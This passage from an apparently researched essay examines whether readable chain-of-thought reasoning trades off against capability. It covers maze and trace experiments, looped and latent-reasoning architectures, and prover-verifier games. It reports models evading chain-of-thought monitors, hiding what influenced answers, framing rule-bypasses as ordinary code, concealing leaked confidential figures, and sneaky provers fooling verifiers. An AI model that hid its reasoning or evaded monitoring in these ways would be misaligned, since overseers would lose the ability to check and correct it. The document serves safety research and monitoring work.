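In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested how much the content of the steps matters by training models on relevant or irrelevant reasoning about mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a reasoning trace (the record of a standard search algorithm looking for the shortest route) and the route itself. For comparison, they trained other models on the same mazes and routes but paired each maze with a trace from a different one.

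Models trained with swapped traces did at least as well as models trained with correct traces. On branching mazes without loops, a model trained on routes alone solved 10% of new mazes, one trained with correct traces solved 80%, and one trained with swapped traces solved 83%. On cave-like mazes with loops, the model trained with correct traces solved 56% and the one trained with swapped traces solved 89%. The models trained with swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

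A difference between the two tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the filler results. The answer to the puzzle with 60 states is a single token, while the answer to the maze task is a whole route, which the model writes one step at a time. The model can keep computing while it writes the route, so the theorem about erased chains doesn't apply directly. This doesn't explain why irrelevant traces helped so much. They may have given the network extra positions to compute with, or taught it something general about mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text acts as an addition to the prompt that makes the input more like the model's training data.

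When the researchers swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that models benefit from traces of a consistent kind, whether or not the traces are correct.

The result did not carry over well to a model already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 branching mazes and tested it on mazes from five different generators. The table gives the share of mazes it solved.

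| Maze generator | Trained on routes only | With correct traces | With swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (used in training) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first search | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Correct traces beat swapped ones on every type of maze. Swapped traces beat having no traces only on the hardest type, by half a percentage point, and did much worse on the drunkard's-walk mazes. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with its main finding because swapped traces still improved greatly on the untrained base model. But training on routes alone also improved greatly on that model. For language models that start with general knowledge, this small test suggests that relevant reasoning is better than irrelevant reasoning, at least when the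 new problems are fairly similar to the old ones.

The maze experiments also provide less evidence about readability than they may seem to, because they vary the relevance of the trace. A swapped trace is as easy to read as a correct one, since it has the same format and describes a sensible search, but it describes the wrong maze. A reader who did not check the trace against the maze might not notice any difference.

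Training on outcomes can make a model's visible reasoning a worse guide to its answers. After the first stage of training in the maze experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The corresponding model for branching mazes improved without such a decline. Both are small models trained on a single puzzle, and neither started with the habits of human language that stabilize the reasoning of large models.

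### Traces that teach models well and readers poorly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people directly about readability. They trained four small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about events that overlap in time. Each training example included one of four kinds of reasoning: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model; summaries of those traces; explanations written after the fact; or short, program-generated traces that pick out the relevant facts and are known to be correct.

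Raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and the program's correct traces gave the weakest results of the four kinds of trace. The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind, and asked each to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings reversed the order, with the program's traces scoring highest on nearly every question about how easy they were to follow, mostly above 4.7, and R1's averaging about 3.4. Readers of R1's traces also reported much more mental effort, at 4.65 compared with 2.31.

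Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the text used to train models from the text that explains answers to users. But length may account for much of the result. R1's traces are long and repetitive, whereas the summaries had to be under 100 words. Longer text is more tiring to read, and a model trained on it probably learns to write more steps before it answers. The traces' length could therefore lower their ratings and also raise the accuracy of models trained on them, even if clarity and usefulness don't conflict.

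An average of 3.4 is also above the middle of the scale. People found R1's traces harder to follow than a short summary, but they could follow them. The experiment compares good explanations with rambling ones, so it can't show what would happen if the reasoning became unreadable. It also uses only one kind of question, in which the accompanying text already contains the relevant fact. A model can learn little from a trace that merely points to that fact.

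### What weaker models can do with the text

People will probably not read most of the reasoning that AI systems produce, and cheaper models may have to check it for them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful stronger models' reasoning traces are to weaker models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then gave two small models increasingly long portions of each trace, from the first few percent to the whole trace, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. A trace's transfer utility is the small models' average success rate across these portions. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all the stronger models had solved.

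The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the highest-performing models rank lowest, but this is too strong:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
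| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |

The third and fourth most accurate models were among the most helpful, and the least helpful model ranked only seventh for accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was fairly weak, at −0.39, while the correlation between transfer utility and length was stronger, at +0.68. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely and may skip steps that a weaker model needs, while Kimi and R1 spell out more. Readers in Bhambri's experiment disliked R1's long traces, but R1's traces were unusually helpful to small models, so legibility depends on who or what is reading.

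Transfer utility also bears on control, because it is related to how well a weak model can check a stronger one. In mathematics, a small monitor was more often right when it flagged traces as wrong if they came from models with high transfer utility. On mistakes that the models made naturally, the monitor scored 0.47 out of 1 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.63 for the smaller, less accurate GPT-OSS-20B. The score combines how many errors the monitor catches with how often its flags are right. For graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The monitor probably lacked the knowledge to check the facts, however clearly a trace set out its steps.

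These are finished models that differ in many ways, so the correlation can't establish that improving a model makes its traces less helpful. The two OpenAI models may have scored low because OpenAI trained them to be brief. Developers could also reward models for traces that weaker models can use, and the resulting small losses or gains in accuracy would be better evidence about the frontier. Experiments on the legibility tax take this approach.

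### Which steps mattered

Even clear text may not show a reader which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in thousands of solutions to mathematics problems. They stopped a small model after a given step, let it continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They called a step consequential if adding it changed that proportion by more than 10 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

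Such steps made up about 2% of the total and did not stand out. In one solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake and should check. The first check made no difference, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. Models without special training did poorly. The researchers trained some of them for the task and examined the 0.5% of steps that the trained models were most confident about. For the better models, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions that ended in a right answer. Measurement noise does not explain the gap, since a score of about 72% was still possible on solutions with right answers despite the noise.

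These readers were language models, so people might do better or worse. The measure of importance is also narrower than the everyday meaning. In Du and colleagues' example of a model evaluating a logical expression, a step may be essential to the argument, but if the model would almost always have written that step or an equivalent one, it doesn't change the odds and scores zero. Someone who wants to know whether the argument is valid can still check that step. The finding matters more to someone who wants to know why the model succeeded or which part of its reasoning to change.

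The same method shows that written reasoning can stop affecting the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 questions about who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Without a suggested answer in the prompt, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With one, only 15% did, because the model was already almost certain to give the suggested answer. It still wrote out its reasoning in full, and to a reader the steps would have seemed to lead to the answer.

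### The cost of insisting on readable language

Each of these experiments varies more than readability. Swapped maze traces are irrelevant as well as misleading, R1's traces are longer than their summaries, and GPT-OSS-120B differs from Kimi in almost every respect. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same problems, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for both correct answers and readable text.

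DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and it often mixed languages within a chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain that were in the intended language. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this reward slightly reduced performance and that the company kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

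Unlike the maze experiments, this test used reinforcement learning on a general language model, the kind of training that produces today's reasoning models. It suggests that improving this one aspect of readability reduces capability, but only slightly. A chain can be entirely in English and still skip steps, use words with unusual private meanings or obscure what drove the answer. A reward that addressed those faults might reduce capability more. The loss might also grow if longer training led models further from ordinary language.

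The claim that legibility and capability are complements is partly supported. Written steps help models reason, and the case for this is strongest on problems with many dependent operations. Both a mathematical argument and a large measured effect support it. The stronger claim, that models reason better because people can read the steps, has little support here. Relevant content helps, and human language is a good medium for it because models have learned so much from human text, but a private code could carry the same content.

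The evidence is no stronger for the opposite claim, that developers must give up readable reasoning to get capable models. Models made large gains in mathematics while writing mostly readable text, and when DeepSeek trained its model to reason in a single language, performance fell only slightly. For now, developers can have both with little loss of performance, mainly because they started from models that already wrote like people.

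## Reasoning inside the network instead of in text

On long serial problems, a standard transformer has to write down its intermediate results. Developers can reduce this need by giving the model more computation before each token, or by letting intermediate results return to the early layers without passing through text. Both changes can make a model more capable and leave a monitor with less to read. If legibility and capability conflict anywhere in language model design, it is probably here.

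### Applying the same layers twice

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026 with openly available weights, is a simple example of recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains how it handles each token:

1. The model turns the token into a list of numbers.
2. The list passes through 22 layers, each with its own weights.
3. The result goes back to the first layer and passes through the same 22 layers again.
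4. The model uses the output of the second round to choose the next token.

The list therefore passes through 44 layer applications, but the model stores the weights of only 22 layers. The 23rd application uses the same weights as the first but computes something new because its input has changed. This design, also called a looped transformer, needs about half as much memory for layer weights as a model with 44 separate layers, but about as much computation and just as much memory for the records of earlier tokens.

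Other looped models run more rounds. Ouro-Thinking, from ByteDance, applies 48 layers four times, for 192 applications. In some designs, the number of rounds varies by token. Users of one research model with 3.5 billion parameters can choose 8, 32 or 64 rounds. Raschka reports that the model's score on a test of everyday common sense levels off after about eight rounds, while its mathematics and programming scores benefit from more. This is consistent with extra rounds mainly adding sequential steps. In separate experiments, looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of information a model could store almost unchanged.

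A looped model can still write a chain of thought. It just does more work before each token of it.

### How depth can replace text

Doubling the number of layers a model applies per token halves the minimum text it needs to solve a problem that takes a fixed number of sequential steps. If a problem needs 1,000 layer applications in sequence, a model that applies 100 per token has to pass its intermediate results through about ten written tokens, while a model that applies 200 needs about five.

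That minimum is far below what reasoning models usually write. A chain of 2,000 tokens at 100 layers each allows 200,000 layer applications in sequence, so the minimum could halve without changing how much a model writes. The minimum is also an underestimate, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 holds only about 17 bits, and many intermediate results take several tokens to write down.

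On some tasks, extra depth could replace more text than this arithmetic suggests. At the rates He and colleagues measured in their 60-state puzzle, a four-layer model would need about 33 written states to work through 1,000 moves, and an eight-layer model only nine. But training may not find such shortcuts, since their models failed to learn the task when they had to skip states.

Recurrent depth is easy to confuse with a design that passes internal states from one token to the next. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this second kind, which combines the chosen token with the last layer's output from the previous position to form the next input.

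The feedback adds no layers, so T tokens and L layers still allow about T × L applications in sequence. It lets the internal state carry forward a calculation longer than L applications, which no longer has to pass through a written token. In the example with 1,000 applications, the model would still produce ten tokens, but they wouldn't have to contain the intermediate results.

Token-to-token feedback may be a bigger change for a monitor than looping. A looped model with 200 applications per token can do at most 200 in a row before something has to go through text. With feedback, hidden reasoning can continue for as long as the model keeps producing tokens.

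Feedback also complicates later audits. Someone with an ordinary model's weights and a saved transcript can recompute its internal states for all the tokens in a single pass. With feedback, they have to go token by token to reconstruct the states exactly. Wang and colleagues tested an approximation on four mathematics answers averaging 420 tokens. After three passes over the whole text, the most likely next token was the same as in the exact reconstruction at 99.88% of positions. An auditor could recover most of the hidden record this way, but would still have to interpret the numbers in it.

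*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by also passing forward the outputs of individual parts of the network's layers.

### How much capability developers gain

Looped models often beat ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but this is partly because they do more computation. *SMELT* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, largely controls for this by comparing looped and ordinary models with nearly equal computation per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens.

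The models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, and the looped version runs the middle six twice, for 18 layer applications in total. To offset the extra computation, the researchers shortened the list of numbers that represents each token from 1,280 to 1,056. They then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the parameter count.

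The researchers trained 16 such pairs, the largest with 54 billion parameters (not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back). They then fitted curves relating computation to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The looped design reached the same loss with 6.8% to 10.0% less training computation at 10²⁰ operations, and 14.7% to 18.0% less at 10²¹. The curves suggest savings of about 20% to 24% at 10²² operations, but this is an extrapolation, and the uncertainty range for two of the three groups of models extends down to zero.

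Conversely, a developer who avoided looping would need roughly 7% to 22% more training computation to reach the same loss. If looping makes reasoning harder to monitor, this real but modest increase is one estimate of the monitorability tax for avoiding it. *SMELT* did not test whether looped models' written reasoning is shorter or harder to follow.

The gain from looping also depends on the kind of model. *SMELT* cites a study by Schwethelm and colleagues of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In that study, applying a set of layers r times helped only about as much as having r^0.46 separate sets. Applying one set twice took as much computation as using two separate sets but helped only as much as about 1.4, so the looped models did worse for the same computation. They also had fewer parameters than the models they were compared with, which may explain the result.

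Little evidence so far suggests that developers gain by looping a model many times. In a small-scale test for *SMELT*, two rounds beat three or four, because each extra round forced the model to be narrower. Nanbeige's developers also settled on two, since a third brought small gains for the extra computation. This could change with larger computing budgets, since another study that *SMELT* cites held the number of parameters fixed and found that the best number of rounds grew with the budget.

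Token-to-token feedback also improves performance. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models in which they could turn the feedback on or off after training. In one model trained on 400 billion tokens, turning it on raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 68.1% to 70.7% and on competition problems from 45.4% to 49.0%. The feedback added less than 1% to the computation for each generated token. Training took more computation, 50% more for that model, because the model had to process some of the data several times.

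Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the feedback often made the model's written reasoning shorter. The effect was weaker after tuning, or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary models had written the examples, so a model that imitated them went back to writing out every step.

If that is right, the length of a chain depends on habit as well as need, and developers have some power to preserve it. But a chain that stays long out of habit may no longer serve as the model's working memory, and it could become less informative. Training the model on its own shorter answers might also make its chains short again, a possibility Wang and colleagues leave for later work. Raschka notes that they also did not check whether making an ordinary model bigger would shorten its reasoning just as much.

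### Whether people can read latent steps

Reasoning inside the network can still be understandable. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, that replace written steps with internal states. After reading a question, each model takes six latent steps before writing its answer. In each step, it feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input without choosing a token.

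Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their steps before their answers settled.

To find out why the latent models had scored well on these puzzles, the researchers trained models on the same data to answer immediately, reason in text or reason latently. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning came within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately, so the earlier advantage probably came from the training data and not from the extra computation. On grade-school mathematics, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

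The latent steps did matter in mathematics, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them there. For each internal state, they listed the ten closest tokens in the model's vocabulary. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lists for successive states contained 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer. Depending on the model, they recovered a complete correct solution for up to 65% to 93% of the problems it solved.

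They also developed a method for cases with no known solution, which generates possible steps, changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the decoded values change as they should. This produced a verified line of reasoning for most right answers, but for only a minority of wrong ones. A person looking for errors would therefore usually have no verified reasoning to read when an answer was wrong, although the failure to decode it could itself be a warning.

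These results are encouraging about small models but are much weaker evidence about large ones. Both designs learned their latent steps from worked solutions in text, so it isn't surprising that the steps resemble written arithmetic. A model that developed its own latent steps through reinforcement learning on final answers would be under less pressure to keep them in that form. In the models studied, moving the reasoning out of text made it less legible without reliably improving capability, and accuracy in mathematics usually fell.

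### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

The most important case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. About two days earlier, the news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth and suggested that this obscures its reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed the design, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers recurrent depth highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

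Whatever its design, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two on tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, a separate model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the tested model did. For example, researchers may add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. The score reflects both the cases the monitor catches and the innocent cases it correctly clears.

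| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Worse at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Better |
| Everything | Worse at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the top row came from Astra writing less. Its chains were shorter, often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

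Comparing chains of equal length helps separate the effect of brevity from other faults. On several tests, the gap largely closed once both models wrote at length, but on two it did not. One of these used health questions, where a patient's stated opinion affected Astra's answers while the chain gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra also did worse on a set of impossible coding tasks when both models' chains were equally short. Part of the reason was Astra's milder wording, which presented a way around the rules as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's chains described it more plainly as bypassing a constraint.

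The improvement in the second row is less reassuring than it looks. On some tests, Astra's final answers more often stated what had influenced them, which OpenAI counts as a real gain in legibility. In another test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was just worse at hiding them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that people could generally understand Astra's written reasoning, but that it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Astra's problem is therefore mainly missing text, with some loss of clarity in the text that remains.

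### How much Astra can do without writing

A model that can solve a problem inside its network has less need to reason in text. Researchers measure this ability by preventing a model from writing out its reasoning and estimating its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. On competition mathematics, the UK institute estimated a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data.

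*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks, on subjects from science to sudoku, and reached a similar but very uncertain estimate of between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had earlier estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at 3 minutes and predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The estimate is uncertain because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so few tasks show where it begins to fail. The usual curve, fitted to the short-answer tests alone, gives 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered, they got 9 minutes.

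A reader objected that the imaginary scores largely determine the answer. The researchers replied that the original curve is not very informative when a model passes nearly everything, and that Astra still fails many puzzles that people solve in a few minutes. Both points seem fair, and they make the exact number hard to trust.

The scores themselves need no imaginary tasks:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
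|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra's prompt was different and pressed it to answer at once, so the comparison isn't exact, but the prompt is unlikely to account for gains this large. A chain of lookups is the kind of serial task that models used to have to work through in writing. Adding meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 500, after each competition problem also raised Astra's score by about 12 points, which fits He and colleagues' account of filler.

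People disagree about what half an hour of unwritten reasoning means for control. One commenter on the estimate argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to explore it. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan an ambitious project or evade good monitors if AI companies were moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. A time horizon measured on mathematics is also a poor measure of planning. If Astra has no token-to-token feedback, a plan too long for one pass would still have to go through its text or actions.

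Astra also weakens a second reason for confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) pointed out that models not only need to write out difficult reasoning but also struggle to suppress information even when told to. OpenAI now measures how well models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lower case. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

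### Why monitorability fell

Whether legibility and capability are substitutes depends a good deal on what caused the fall. If recurrent depth caused it, developers could reverse it by giving up a modest gain in efficiency, but if the cause was general progress, they would face the same problem with any design.

The argument for an architectural cause is that extra internal computation replaces written steps, and Astra improved greatly on tasks that need many steps in a row. But Pachocki's statement allows at most twice GPT-4's depth, which by the simple arithmetic above would only halve the text a model needs, while the time horizon rose more than eightfold, from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. This mismatch is evidence against architecture as the sole cause. It doesn't rule out architecture as a contributor, because minutes of human work and layers are different units, and a little extra depth could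 conceivably make a whole class of problems solvable.

Raschka's simpler explanation is that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody worries that Sol is much less interpretable. Raschka's explanation fits the finding that Astra's chains are mostly just shorter, but it doesn't explain the tests on which Astra remained harder to monitor when it wrote as much as Sol. It is also less comforting than Raschka suggests, because a monitor has less evidence when a model writes less, whatever the reason.

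Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes. The first is that pressure to make messages look good may spread to the reasoning. OpenAI has tried not to supervise chains of thought, so that models have no incentive to hide anything there, but models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. The third is that better pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, lets them do more without writing, which is close to Raschka's view.

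After its own investigation, OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain why Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought. It does not make the same claim about the shorter chains or the overall fall in monitorability. Pachocki's public reply to The Information's report was broader, attributing the negative trend to reasons that do not depend on architecture, but he gave no experiment to support it. OpenAI also reports that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and that this went along with its growing ability to work without written reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chains to any significant extent.

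Experiments could separate these explanations. To test the effect of architecture, developers could train a looped model and an ordinary one with equal computation on the same data, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare how much their chains of thought reveal on problems they solve equally well. A test that takes less compute would use one model that can run with different numbers of rounds. If depth replaces text, the model should write more to solve the same problem when it gets fewer rounds.

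If Raschka's explanation is right, ordinary models will also become harder to monitor as they improve, but this loss of monitorability will largely disappear on problems hard enough to make them write at length. If Pachocki is right about supervised exchanges, the loss should instead grow during reinforcement learning and be greatest in long tasks with many messages and tool calls. Developers could test Pachocki's account by training two copies of a model and supervising such exchanges in only one. The UK institute has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of a task, which fits Pachocki's account, but longer tasks also differ in other ways.

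The existing evidence suggests that capability explains most of the reasoning missing from the text, and something in training probably explains part of the rest. If so, legibility and capability do conflict, because a model that needs fewer written steps will tend to give a monitor less to read. Developers can still reduce the conflict by making the model write more and by avoiding training that makes the remaining text less candid.

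### Objections and OpenAI's limit

Several safety researchers objected to recurrent depth, though they did not claim it had made Astra harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that they feared it would become normal, and that other companies would go further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

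Models could repeat their layers many more times. The research model with 3.5 billion parameters has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing ones, so it applies 8 layers per token with one round and 260 with 64 rounds. Going from one round to 64 would cut the least text needed for 1,000 sequential layer applications from 125 tokens to four. The results favouring two rounds suggest that using many rounds isn't yet worthwhile, so companies would give up little by agreeing on a standard now. Agreement would be harder once somebody had found a way to benefit from many rounds.

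Pachocki shares much of the concern and said he wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race toward models that can't be monitored. People on both sides of the dispute had co-written the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring (TNW, 2026). *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* is more pessimistic, arguing that monitoring is OpenAI's main way of checking how its models reason and that Pachocki himself says the company's ability to rely on it is diminishing.

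OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for the limit. It also doesn't specify how OpenAI would stay within the limit, since the company would count other methods, such as monitors that read the network's internal activity. This position is defensible if those methods work. It would mean keeping some control over models while giving up part of the legibility that lets people check them directly.

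OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional work while producing 22% fewer output tokens. This continues the trend towards doing more with less text, although the token count doesn't show how much of the missing text would have helped a monitor.

When testers told the models to avoid detection, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did so better than Sol, and the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better still at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models' safety reports, concludes that such monitoring already has little value where it matters, or soon will, but he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch some sabotage and escape attempts.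 Without a figure for OpenAI's limit, outsiders can't tell how much closer GPT-6.2 Astra has come to it.

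## Training models to produce solutions that others can check

Developers can reward a model both for right answers and for solutions that a weaker checker accepts, then measure how much accuracy the model loses. Kirchner and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. They trained the same starting model in different ways on the same kind of problem, whereas Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models.

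### How the prover–verifier game works

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a large language model, the prover, writes solutions to word problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong ones that do. Pretraining the prover took about 1,000 times as much computation as pretraining the verifier, so the verifier stands in for a person who has to check a more capable system.

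Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers gather solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. They train a fresh verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning, assigning the two roles at random.
3. They add the new prover's solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the next verifier's training data.

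A trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to look for subtler flaws.

The aim is to come close to completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a deceptive prover.

The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v, between 0 and 1, and on whether the solution fits the assigned role. If it does, q = 1, and otherwise q = 0. The theory requires two things of this reward:

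- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the provers give their best response. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution. Real networks can't, and training reaches at best an approximate equilibrium.

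The reward that worked best in practice violated the first requirement. It gave −1 to every solution with a below-average score, so an unconvincing solution of the right kind could earn less than a convincing one of the wrong kind. A reward closer to the theory did worse. The researchers suspect it let the two roles drift into different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without learning to find errors.

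### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another copy of the prover only for correctness. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the models, collecting about 16,000 judgements. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 80% for the prover trained for correctness and 60% for the one trained for checkability. Since OpenAI says that checkability training kept half of the gain from correctness training, the starting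 model must have been right about 40% of the time.

| Prover | Accuracy | Errors by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | low |
| Trained for correctness only | 80% | nearly twice as many |
| Trained for checkability | 60% | about the same as for the starting model |

The legibility tax, the gap in accuracy between the two trained provers, is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

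With a legibility tax this large, checkable solutions may give little protection against ordinary mistakes. Out of 100 answers, the correctness-only model gets 20 wrong and the checkable model gets 40 wrong. If judges miss errors at twice the rate in the correctness-only model's solutions, they miss about the same number from each model, and the checkable model also gives 20 fewer right answers. This estimate is rough, because the judges' mistakes include rejecting correct solutions. The ratio for missed errors may well be higher than two, since the judges' accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve. The game did make verifiers harder to fool with deliberate errors. After the first round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any new sneaky prover to beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation.

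The benefit also depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, and the prover ended up both weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but not very legible. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these results, but they suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all and that a prover of equal size can predict the verifier's mistakes. If so, developers who want solutions that people can check shouldn't simply use the strongest verifier they have.

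Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. More importantly, the same text had to serve as the prover's working memory and as its explanation to the checker. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

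### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, reads the solver's work and writes a new solution for the verifier. In its honest role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must write a solution that supports a wrong one.

They changed the definition of completeness to match. The verifier must accept every correct solution, but the solver no longer has to solve every problem correctly. This separates checkability from accuracy, which depends only on the solver.

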